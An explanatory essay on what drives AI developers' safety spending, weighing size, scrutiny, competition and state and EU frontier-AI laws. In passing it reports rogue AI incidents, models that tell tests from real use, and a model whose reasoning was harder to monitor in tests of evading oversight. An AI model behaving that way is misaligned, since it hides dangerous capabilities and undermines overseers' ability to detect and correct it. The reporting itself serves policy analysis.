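# What makes AI developers invest in safety: company size, public scrutiny, competition and regulation

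## What are the competing claims, and what counts as safety investment?

AI developers decide largely for themselves how much to spend on making their systems safe. The decision matters most at frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write text and software, and increasingly carry out tasks on computers without a person watching each step. The possible harms range from bad medical advice to cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for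 and what it will do when it finds them. Most such measures remain voluntary, so it is important to know what leads developers to do more or less. People disagree about this on two points.

### The two disputes

One disagreement is about whether large companies do more for safety than small ones. Some argue that they do, because a growing company attracts regulators, journalists and lawyers, whose scrutiny pushes it to do more. Sceptics reply that a large company can also withstand the scrutiny, or respond with paperwork instead of safety work, while a smaller rival still building its reputation may have better reasons to be careful.

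The other disagreement is whether competition or government regulation produces more safety investment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case for competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a company that behaves responsibly can start a "race to the top", in which rivals raise their own safety effort to keep up. He gives the example of recruitment. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, and he reports interest from rivals rather than spending, but the mechanism he describes is concrete.

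Amodei does support regulation, though. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives", in which each company reduces its safety effort because its rivals might do the same. In his later essay, he proposes mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development. The technology investor David Sacks complained that Amodei wants a DMV for AI, referring to the American driver-licensing office known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), who reported the remark, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

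Legal liability falls between these positions. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) attributed to President Trump and others the view that companies have reason to make safe products because they could face civil or criminal liability if they fail. Liability is a form of law, but it applies after harm occurs, whereas most of what people call regulation sets requirements beforehand. Amodei wants both. "Competition or regulation" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the disagreement, much of which is about how much market incentives can achieve before law has to supplement them.

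*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* puts a version of this question into mathematics. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider sells a language model to firms that build products on it, and both can spend on safety. If the provider invests *n*, each firm responds by investing

*k\** = max(0, *k_m* − *n^ρ*),

where *k_m* is roughly the total safety the firm aims for and *n^ρ* is the part that the provider's work already supplies. For a given *k_m*, then, extra safety from the provider displaces safety work by the firm until the firm does none at all. In that range a legal minimum on the provider changes who does the work more than how much of it there is. The paper still finds that a moderate minimum is always beneficial in this range, because the provider left alone does less than the best amount. Once the firms have stopped investing, the minimum is beneficial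 if the market is not overly competitive or if the provider has little bargaining power. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not observations of real companies. They do suggest that "does regulation work?" has no single answer even on paper.

### From size to lower risk

The claim about size is that a larger developer comes under more pressure, that this pressure leads it to invest more in safety, and that the investment lowers the risk. Any one of these steps can fail while the others hold, and the events of 2026 show how.

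AI developers can come under pressure over safety without anyone noticing that they have grown. Fortune (2026) described an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. A wave of incidents with rogue AI systems prompted the letter. Size may still have contributed indirectly, since only a company with a great deal of money can train the sort of model that causes such incidents, but this is different from the claim that size itself draws attention.

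It is hard to observe whether pressure leads to investment. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training after the letter, and according to Fortune, some people in the industry saw the pauses as its direct result. But the letter and the pauses both followed the same incidents, which might have led the companies to pause anyway. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed the letter, so some of the pressure came from people who set the companies' priorities.

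Companies can also respond to pressure by producing documents instead of working on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi noted that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and keeps its own separate policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

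Even when a developer does spend money on safety, the spending may not lower risk. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which means that dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. A developer could double its testing budget and still miss them. The same problem applies to the dispute over competition and regulation, because pressure from any source lowers risk only if it leads to actual safety work that is effective.

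### Five forms of safety investment

Safety investment is any money, staff or computing power that a developer uses, and any delay or forgone revenue it accepts, to reduce harm from its systems. The definition has to be this broad because most of this investment would not appear as a line in a budget.

Money is the simplest form of safety investment. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests would cost around $235,000, or 0.12 per cent of the $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini model. The figures are two years old and cover only one kind of safety work. Wilson used them to argue that testing is too cheap to slow anyone down. At that price, a developer could also appear diligent on testing while spending almost nothing, so spending on tests alone is a poor measure of effort.

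Safety investment can include staff, as in Anthropic's announcement of November 2026. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to work on alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions), security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. In a transfer like this, the company pays the employees' salaries and also gives up the work they would have done to improve its product.

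The same announcement gives an example involving computing power. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make it harder for hackers to steal the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model operates. The phrase "in order to reduce harm" is harder to apply here, because stolen weights could endanger the public if someone stripped out the safeguards, but they are also the company's most valuable property. Mathur adds that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Even a company with no interest in safety would want some of this protection, and it seems impossible to tell from outside how much.

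Delay has recently had more attention than any other form of safety investment. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a wait of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could therefore be a large part of a company's lead.

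Forgone revenue is the income a developer would have earned from a product it held back or restricted. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". The cost is hard to estimate because the sales might be lost or only delayed, and Anthropic had continued to release updates to its existing models in the preceding months. WPXI reported that its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Many things affect one day's trading, but the rise is a reason not to assume that what a company calls a sacrifice has made its owners poorer.

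Most of these examples rest on what one company has chosen to disclose about itself. The forms of investment also overlap. Delaying a model usually means forgoing revenue, for example, so adding the forms together would count some efforts twice.

### Safety that customers notice, and safety that protects other people

A hospital that buys an AI system cares whether the system invents drug doses, and it can complain or switch to a competitor if that happens. This kind of safety, which includes reliability and the protection of customers' data, is part of the product's quality, and a developer can expect customers to pay for it. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, published when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, credited the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business.

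Now suppose the developer trains the model to refuse help with making a pathogen. This improves the product for almost no customers and may make it worse for a biologist with a legitimate question. It protects potential victims of an attack, most of whom have no dealings with the developer. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm. Without it, the developer would bear $4 million of that harm through lawsuits and lost business, and strangers would bear the other $46 million. Installing the safeguard would leave society $40 million better off but the developer $6 million worse off, so a developer that considers only its own finances will leave it out, however well it understands the danger. If courts could make it pay for $15 million of the harm, the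 same developer would install the safeguard out of self-interest.

Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, and their example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims bear psychological and social costs that never enter the cost of developing the product. They add that the incentive to invest weakens further when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Liability could correct this in principle. In practice a victim may struggle to connect the injury to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that built the application, and the user. Competition makes matters worse when extra testing delays a release and a less cautious rival takes the customers. (When and how strongly this happens is a question for the models of racing, which come later.)

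The argument implies that developers will invest too little in protecting third parties, though they may still invest something. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Reputation, staff opinion, fear of future laws and conscience may all have contributed to these decisions.

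The boundary is also less clear than the two examples suggest. An AI agent that ignores its instructions might delete a customer's files or break into another company's servers, so work on obedience serves both groups. A single product can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that on one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Customers would notice that improvement, but few would notice another of OpenAI's findings, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests of the model's ability to evade oversight.

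Evidence that "safety sells" therefore has to be checked for which kind of safety customers wanted. In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some customers were uneasy. Business customers could still like Anthropic for its safety, because they may want both a dependable model now and the next one on time.

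### Which companies are large?

Company size has at least five measures: revenue, valuation, headcount, the computing power used in training, and the parent company's assets. The ranking of developers by size depends on which measure is used.

Anthropic is very large by its own revenue, which Kahn had on course for $65 billion a year in August 2026. Google DeepMind has no comparable figure because Google's AI spending sits inside Alphabet, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out. DeepMind looks very small if only the revenue earned under its own name is counted, but far larger than Anthropic if Alphabet's assets are included. xAI likewise looks much bigger if Elon Musk's other companies are included. Headcount raises the same difficulty, since Alphabet employs many people whose work is unrelated to frontier models.

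Another drawback of valuation is that it changes quickly. Anthropic reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and had settled at around $1.3 trillion when Scripps News reported the delay less than two weeks later. The company's exposure to scrutiny presumably had not also fallen by a third, which is a problem for any theory that links safety effort to valuation.

The best measure of a company's size depends on the pressure being studied. For lawsuits, it is the assets a court could reach. For public attention, it is probably the number of users or how well known the company is. Some rules set their thresholds by training compute, though Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which such thresholds may not capture. A finding that larger developers do more for safety can therefore hold for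 one measure of size but not another.

Company size is also hard to separate from competition. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Few companies can pay that, and those that can are large or have large backers. Wilson attributes the market's concentration to this expense rather than to the cost of safety tests. Fewer rivals usually means larger ones, so if large developers in a concentrated market invest more in safety, the reason could be that they attract more scrutiny or that they face less competition and can take more time. A simple comparison of large and small companies can't distinguish between these explanations.

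A company can be very large and still have close rivals, so it may be possible to separate the effects of size and competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic are "definitely vulnerable" to cheaper competitors. The same article cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed American models by little more than four months. Von Thun thinks many of the companies' views on safety are genuine, but he also sees a commercial interest in rules that would slow down the competitors behind them. If he is right, regulation could change both how many rivals there are and how large the surviving companies become.

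## Why would outside scrutiny grow with a company's size?

The argument that larger developers do more for safety assumes that outsiders watch large companies more closely than small ones. Sociologists and accounting researchers were debating this assumption long before frontier developers existed. Some of their theories imply that scrutiny keeps rising as a company grows. Others imply that a very small company has as much reason to behave well as a very large one, or that mid-sized companies are the most careful. Most of this research covers other industries, so it gives reasons to expect a pattern among AI developers but doesn't show that one exists.

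### Pressure to resemble other organisations

The best-known theory of outside pressure explains why organisations become similar, and it deals with size only indirectly. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell looked at organisations in the same field, meaning competitors together with their suppliers, customers and regulators. They argued that three kinds of pressure often lead managers who try to change their organisations to make them more like the others.

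Coercive pressure comes from the law and from powerful bodies that an organisation depends on. A factory installs pollution controls because the law requires them, but the pressure can also be informal. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the two sociologists' example of WNET in New York, the largest public television station in the United States. WNET relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had slashed, so it was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington.

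Mimetic pressure is pressure to imitate. Managers who can't tell which methods work will often copy an organisation that seems successful, because this is easier than working out their own answer. Such copying is probably common in AI safety, where nobody is sure which precautions are enough. A developer writing its first safety framework might well start from a competitor's.

Normative pressure comes from professions. People with the same training carry the same ideas about how an organisation should work from one employer to the next, and consultants spread such ideas too. WNET had many small, independent departments until consultants suggested a more top-down structure. Harrison writes that it then looked just like any other broadcaster. AI researchers who change employers could spread ideas about safety testing in the same way.

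DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to keep copying one another even without evidence that it made them more efficient. If several developers have similar safety policies, that may only reflect what they think a respectable developer should publish. Similarity is also weak evidence of why they adopted those policies. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* that many later researchers reversed the theory by treating similarity as the reason practices spread. The original argument was that practices spread and similarity may follow. So we can't tell from the number of safety frameworks published in 2025 whether developers were responding to lawmakers, to each other or to their own staff.

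The theory is ambiguous about size. Its hypotheses concern dependence on others for resources, uncertainty about goals and technology, and how professional a field has become. DiMaggio and Powell suggested that an organisation with more employees or customers feels more pressure to offer what others offer, which would make large developers conform more. But resource dependence would make small developers conform more, since a startup that will run out of cash in six months has to please its investors, whereas Google DeepMind has Alphabet's backing. Coercive pressure falls harder on large companies when lawmakers target them, for example by including a size threshold in an AI law.

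### Political costs

Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, connected size to scrutiny much more directly while trying to explain why companies lobby for or against changes to accounting rules. Governments can take wealth from a company through taxes, regulation or antitrust cases, and high reported profits make this easier for politicians to justify. Watts and Zimmerman called the resulting losses political costs and expected them to fall most heavily on large companies, a prediction later researchers call the political cost hypothesis.

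They also expected these costs to grow faster than the company. Their example was Superior Oil, which had sales of $333 million in 1974, compared with Exxon, which had sales of $42 billion. They thought Exxon suffered far more from antitrust action and demands for corporate responsibility, though they offered this as casual observation and did not measure it. One way to write the idea is

*C* = *aS^b*, with *b* > 1,

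where *C* is political costs, *S* is sales and *a* is a constant. If *b* is 1.2, a company with ten times the sales has about 16 times the political costs. If *b* is exactly 1, it has ten times the costs, and the burden per dollar of sales is the same as for the smaller company. The numbers are only an illustration, but the distinction affects what one should look for in AI. A large developer could face more scrutiny in total, and spend more on safety in total, while spending no more of each dollar than a small one.

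The hypothesis is testable because it has a slightly odd consequence. A large company should sometimes support a rule that makes its profits look smaller, because smaller profits attract less attention. Other companies should oppose the rule if the extra bookkeeping would cost them enough to make lobbying worthwhile. Watts and Zimmerman checked this against letters that companies had sent to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. The companies' positions were consistent with the hypothesis.

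This is fairly indirect evidence for the claim about AI. The letters suggest that large companies acted as though they feared political attention, but they do not show how much attention the companies received, let alone that they behaved better because of it. Reporting lower profits changes only how a company looks to politicians. Watts and Zimmerman listed social responsibility campaigns and lobbying alongside accounting choices as ways to avoid government intervention. A large developer can therefore reduce its political costs in several ways, and safety work may not be the cheapest.

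In this theory, politicians are also attracted to wealthy companies, including those that have done no harm. A very profitable developer with an excellent safety record would still be a tempting target on taxes or market power, so some of the scrutiny that comes with size would have nothing to do with safety.

### How activists choose companies

Campaigners have limited time and money, so they also have to choose which companies to pursue. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) describes how the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child investigated this choice in the anti-sweatshop movement, which campaigned in the 1990s against bad conditions in clothing factories. They studied 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies between 1993 and 2000. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, they combined corporate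 databases with reports of activism in the trade journals *Bobbin* and *Women's Wear Daily*. Their sample included companies that activists had ignored, whereas much earlier research had looked only at heavily targeted companies and so couldn't show what set them apart.

Activists tended to target companies that were large, had prominent brands or had good reputations, and a company with all three was almost certain to be targeted. Relying heavily on foreign factories did not make a company a more likely target, even though people often described the movement as a backlash against globalisation.

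Bartley and Child give the example of Tultex, a sportswear maker. A factory in Mexico that sewed shirts for Tultex had similar wages and hours to a nearby one that made jeans for Liz Claiborne, and both recruited young women. Activists scrutinised Liz Claiborne over its suppliers in Central America but left Tultex alone. Tultex had invested little in its brands' image and was not highly regarded in the business world, so a campaign had little reputation to damage. Bartley calls the companies that activists prefer to target "shamable". Brayden King, who studies activism against companies at Northwestern University, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the worst companies sometimes escape attention because they have invested little in their brand or reputation.

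Worse conduct may also explain part of the result. The most likely targets were "branded marketers" such as Nike, which design and advertise their products but do little or no manufacturing or retailing themselves. Bartley suspects that these companies also squeezed their suppliers harder than others did. If he is right, activists were partly responding to that conduct, and fame explains less than it first appears to.

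The study's main limitation on the question of size is that all 151 companies were large, so it can't show whether activists would have ignored a company with 50 employees. Size was also only one of the things that attracted activists. A developer whose chatbot is a household name may be a better target than a bigger but lesser-known company that sells models to other businesses. Critics can also hold a developer to its promises if it advertises its caution, so Anthropic should be easier to shame than a rival of the same size that never claimed to be careful. A reputation for safety may therefore attract some of the pressure that makes a company keep its word.

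There is some evidence that the pressure had consequences. According to Ohio State University, an earlier study by Bartley found that anti-sweatshop campaigns reduced sales for specialised clothing and footwear brands, and that major events in the campaign hurt share prices for at least a while. Wetterberg (2007) reports that many of the large, branded clothing companies that activists had targeted adopted codes of conduct and monitoring over the course of a decade. She found it unclear whether smaller or unbranded companies had followed, although they can hardly have missed what was happening. If they did not follow, then imitation was a much weaker force in that industry than direct attack. (Whether such codes change anything in practice is a separate problem, which comes up for AI developers too.)

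### Reasons to doubt that effort rises with size

Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman (2001), in *Middle-Status Conformity*, argued that organisations in the middle of a status order conform the most. Those at the top can break a convention without anyone questioning their standing, and those at the bottom have little standing to lose. Those in the middle want acceptance but can't be sure of it, so they follow convention. Phillips and Zuckerman tested the idea on Silicon Valley law firms, some of which took on family law although corporate lawyers tended to look down on it, and on stock analysts, who seldom advise anyone to sell. The results in both markets fitted their prediction.

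If status follows size, mid-sized AI developers should stick most closely to the industry's safety norms, while larger and smaller ones deviate more. But status doesn't always follow size. A laboratory founded by famous researchers may have high status and very few employees. Conformity is also different from safety. A leader that is free to ignore a norm is equally free to exceed it, and Amodei's race to the top depends on a leader doing so. If the norms are lax, the developers that follow them most closely will be lax too. The theory therefore predicts that leading developers will differ from one another more than mid-sized ones do, with some exceeding the norms and others ignoring them.

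Krishna Udayasankar (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Firm Size*, proposed nearly the opposite curve. Based on companies' visibility, access to resources and scale of operation, he argued that very small and very large companies are equally motivated to take part in social responsibility programmes, and that medium-sized companies are the least motivated. A very large company is already visible and can afford such programmes, while a very small one might use them to get noticed or to attract support it lacks. A medium-sized company gains less either way. The argument was theoretical and not based on company data, but a new AI developer might similarly advertise its safety work to win its first big customers, then relax once it has them.

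Large companies may also be better at resisting pressure. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) analyses AI startups using a range of responses to outside demands set out by the management scholar Christine Oliver. At one end is acquiescence, in which an organisation does what outsiders expect. It can also compromise between conflicting demands, avoid them by hiding that it does not conform, or defy them openly. The most active response is manipulation, in which the organisation tries to co-opt or control whoever is applying the pressure. Oliver expected more resistance when demands conflict with each other or with the organisation's goals. She also expected more resistance to demands imposed by law than to those that spread as voluntary norms.

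Lobbying can be a form of manipulation in this sense, and it takes money and access to officials. As a developer grows, it gains more of both but also attracts more scrutiny. If, beyond a certain size, the ability to lobby grows faster than the scrutiny, the largest developers would face less pressure than those just below them. That would also put the peak somewhere in the middle, but the cause would be money and political access rather than status, as in Phillips and Zuckerman's explanation.

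### Pressure on small AI companies

Interviews by Winecoff and Watkins suggest that small AI companies also face outside pressure. They spoke to 23 entrepreneurs at 20 American startups, each of which had raised less than $50 million or had not gone past its Series B, an early round of venture funding. Seven worked in healthcare, six in business analytics and five in fitness and wellness. The study appeared a few months before ChatGPT and covers companies that build AI products, many of them with models that universities or large technology companies had already trained. It is useful here as historical evidence and as a rare look at how pressure affects companies unknown to the public.

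Much of the pressure came from investors. The entrepreneurs generally cared about scientific rigour, but many of their investors could not judge it or were not interested. Two entrepreneurs recalled investors dismissing presentations about the science as "science projects" or "high school projects". Another said the venture capitalists at a previous startup wanted hype and press coverage so they could raise the next round at a higher valuation, even though the business needed to grow slowly.

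Investors and customers also had fixed ideas about what a good result looks like. One entrepreneur explained that people wanted to see an accuracy of 90 per cent or above, so the company would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy if necessary. This means counting a model as right if the correct answer is among its five best guesses instead of its three best, which can raise the score without improving the model. Another entrepreneur had taken more care, using more varied training data so that the system would work in a wider range of cases. The system's scores then looked worse than those of competitors with less realistic data, and the company lost credibility.

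Most of the entrepreneurs who discussed privacy law approved of it, and some adopted protections before they had to, although one company was operating in the United States to avoid the stricter European rules for the time being. Entrepreneurs were much less happy with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical products. One said that the approval process was part of the reason her company gave up AI products that she believed could save lives. She also thought it unfair that the FDA was hard on startups it did not know when it already had relationships with Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson. But another entrepreneur saw a commercial benefit, because customers trusted FDA approval more than statistics.

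Winecoff and Watkins take the contrast as support for Oliver, since the entrepreneurs complied more willingly with rules that matched their own values. They also offer a simpler explanation: privacy rules apply to everyone in the same way, while FDA approval takes money and expertise that a startup may not have. We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right. If the simpler one is, the same legal requirement is harder for a small company to meet than for a large one, even when regulators pay more attention to the large one.

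Professional and social norms had more mixed effects. A few startups had designed their algorithms to work equally well for different racial groups, partly from conviction and partly because they wanted to serve international or diverse customers. Other entrepreneurs knew about racial bias in AI but thought it irrelevant to their own models, or saw it as a priority only in areas such as healthcare and finance.

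The entrepreneurs had some freedom to resist investors. Several avoided venture capital, and five described using crowdfunding, which left them with more control. One who could afford to decline money called this a "luxury". Many others told investors what they wanted to hear but kept their own standards in the technical work, so their companies' practices were sometimes better than their marketing.

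Winecoff and Watkins say their sample is too small to generalise from, and they interviewed nobody at a large company. Their interviews are still evidence against the idea that scrutiny begins when a company becomes big. They only partly support Udayasankar's U-shaped curve, because much of the pressure on these startups was to exaggerate.

### The patterns to look for among AI developers

The theories lead to different expectations about what happens as developers get larger.

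| Theory | Expected pattern | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political costs | Scrutiny rises with size | Large, profitable companies are tempting targets for government |
| Activist targeting | Scrutiny rises with size, and more for famous brands | A well-known, respected company is easier to shame |
| U-shaped relation | Effort is lowest among medium-sized developers | Small companies want to be noticed, and large ones already are |
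| Middle-status conformity | Conformity to norms is highest in the middle | Leaders are secure, and those at the bottom have little to lose |
| Resistance through lobbying | Pressure may fall among the very largest | Money and access help a company to fend off demands |
| Institutional theory | No single pattern | Dependence, uncertainty and professional norms matter more than size itself |

More than one of these can be true, because they are not all about the same thing. Politicians might watch the biggest developer most closely while a mid-sized one follows the industry's norms most faithfully. A finding that large developers receive more attention would support the political cost hypothesis, but it would not be evidence for or against Phillips and Zuckerman's argument.

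For safety effort itself, a simple test would fit the equation

*E* = *a* + *b* ln *S* + *c* (ln *S*)²,

where *E* is some measure of effort, such as the share of staff who work on safety, and *S* is the developer's size. If *b* is positive and *c* is close to zero, effort rises steadily with size. A positive *c* gives a U and a negative *c* gives a peak, provided that the turning point, at ln *S* = −*b*/2*c*, lies within the range of sizes in the data. With only a dozen or so developers to compare, one unusual company could change the answer.

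The range of sizes is a bigger difficulty. Frontier developers are nearly all large by ordinary standards, so a comparison among them might capture only the right-hand side of the U-shaped curve. That side looks like a steady rise, so researchers could easily attribute to political costs a pattern that Udayasankar also predicts. Adding small startups would fill in the left-hand side, but most of them do not train frontier models, and their safety work is too different for an easy comparison. Following one developer as it grows avoids this problem, but other things change along with its size. Anthropic, for example, has grown very quickly, but its models became more capable over the same period, and the added capability could have increased both the scrutiny and the safety work regardless of the company's size.

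## Do the largest AI developers face the most pressure?

Legal pressure is the easiest kind to check, because a statute has to define whom it applies to. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three include a developer's size in the definition. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the amount of computing power used to train a model. Investigations, hearings and open letters have no such definitions, so we have to infer the reasons for them from which developers were targeted.

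### Size thresholds in law

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Under the text of the act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law does not cover a company that has never started to train such a model, whatever its revenue.

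The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same two tests. New York originally defined large developers by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. She had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July and became the first state to require an independent audit,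 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test. Article 51 of the AI Act (copy published by activeMind.legal) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also decide to put a model in that class if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models at the time.

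The table lists the main duties. The European entries are based on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper examined the safety chapter of the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments for each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | In effect from 1 January 2026 |
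| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours; file details of ownership every two years; pay a share of the regulator's costs | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | Much the same as New York, but file every year; hire an independent auditor every year | Filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of models the Commission designates | Keep a safety framework; assess and reduce risks; secure the model; report incidents | Enacted June 2024 |

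The state laws apply these duties mostly to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A frontier developer below the revenue line must still report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. In all three states, then, crossing $500 million in revenue brings more obligations and the threat of a fine.

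Above that line the law barely distinguishes between companies. Anthropic, on course for $65 billion a year in August 2026, was 130 times over the threshold, yet its duties under SB 53 are the same as those of a developer with $501 million. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 per cent of the smaller company's annual revenue and about 0.0015 per cent of Anthropic's. Watts and Zimmerman expected political costs to grow faster than the company. The legal pressure in these statutes jumps once and then stays level, so it shrinks relative to revenue as a developer grows. (New York and Illinois also charge large developers "pro rata" for the cost of running the system. If the regulators calculate the shares by revenue, this part would rise with size.)

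A large developer's risk of being fined depends more on its own promises than on further growth. All three states can fine a large developer for not following its own framework, so if two such companies have the same revenue, the one with the more demanding framework has more ways to break the law.

### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies rather than depend on the properties of particular models. They mainly criticize the compute threshold.

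The threshold of 10^26 operations is a rough stand-in for a model's capability, and it works only as long as capability depends mainly on training compute. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, which does better on many tasks when it has more computing power when it is used. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that had the same threshold and was vetoed by Newsom.

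Training compute is also difficult to define. If a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, should the repeated work count twice? Should the total include the computing power used to generate artificial training data? If a model keeps learning after its release, does every use of it count as training? Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would have to audit training runs to catch this, which would take a lot of effort without making anyone safer.

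Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating models based on whether they have shown dangerous abilities would punish developers for looking for them. If finding a dangerous property brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to investigate, and the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these properties.

Their most persuasive point, I think many readers will find, is about risks that do not belong to any one model.

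A rule about the properties of individual models would not cover a developer that fails to guard a valuable algorithmic secret, fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems, or quietly abolishes an internal safety committee. Nor would it cover two models that are each fairly safe but could be dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent and a weaker model that holds data on biological threats.

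Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, because a pill that has left the factory does not normally become riskier when something changes at the manufacturer. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so the rules for banks depend partly on features of the bank, such as its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a pill, because the company that runs it needs to monitor it continuously.

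For example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems at the time. A high spending threshold would spare startups and let a government with few technical experts concentrate on the companies that matter most. It would also need updating less often, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

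There is also a reasonable case for compute thresholds. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that, for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability and is fairly simple to define, measure and verify. The most compute-intensive models are also so expensive that a threshold at their level automatically exempts small developers. On enforcement, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how the need for huge amounts of compute and energy let regulators see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict what the resulting models could do.

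The two approaches picked out nearly the same companies as long as capable models required enormous training runs. They pick out different companies when a company, rich or poor, builds a powerful small model.

The state laws are a compromise in which computing power determines whether a developer is covered and revenue determines how heavy its duties are. Some duties apply to the whole company, including its internal governance and its treatment of whistleblowers. But the framework applies only to the developer's frontier models, so a successor to o1-mini that fell below 10^26 operations could fall outside it even though its developer was covered.

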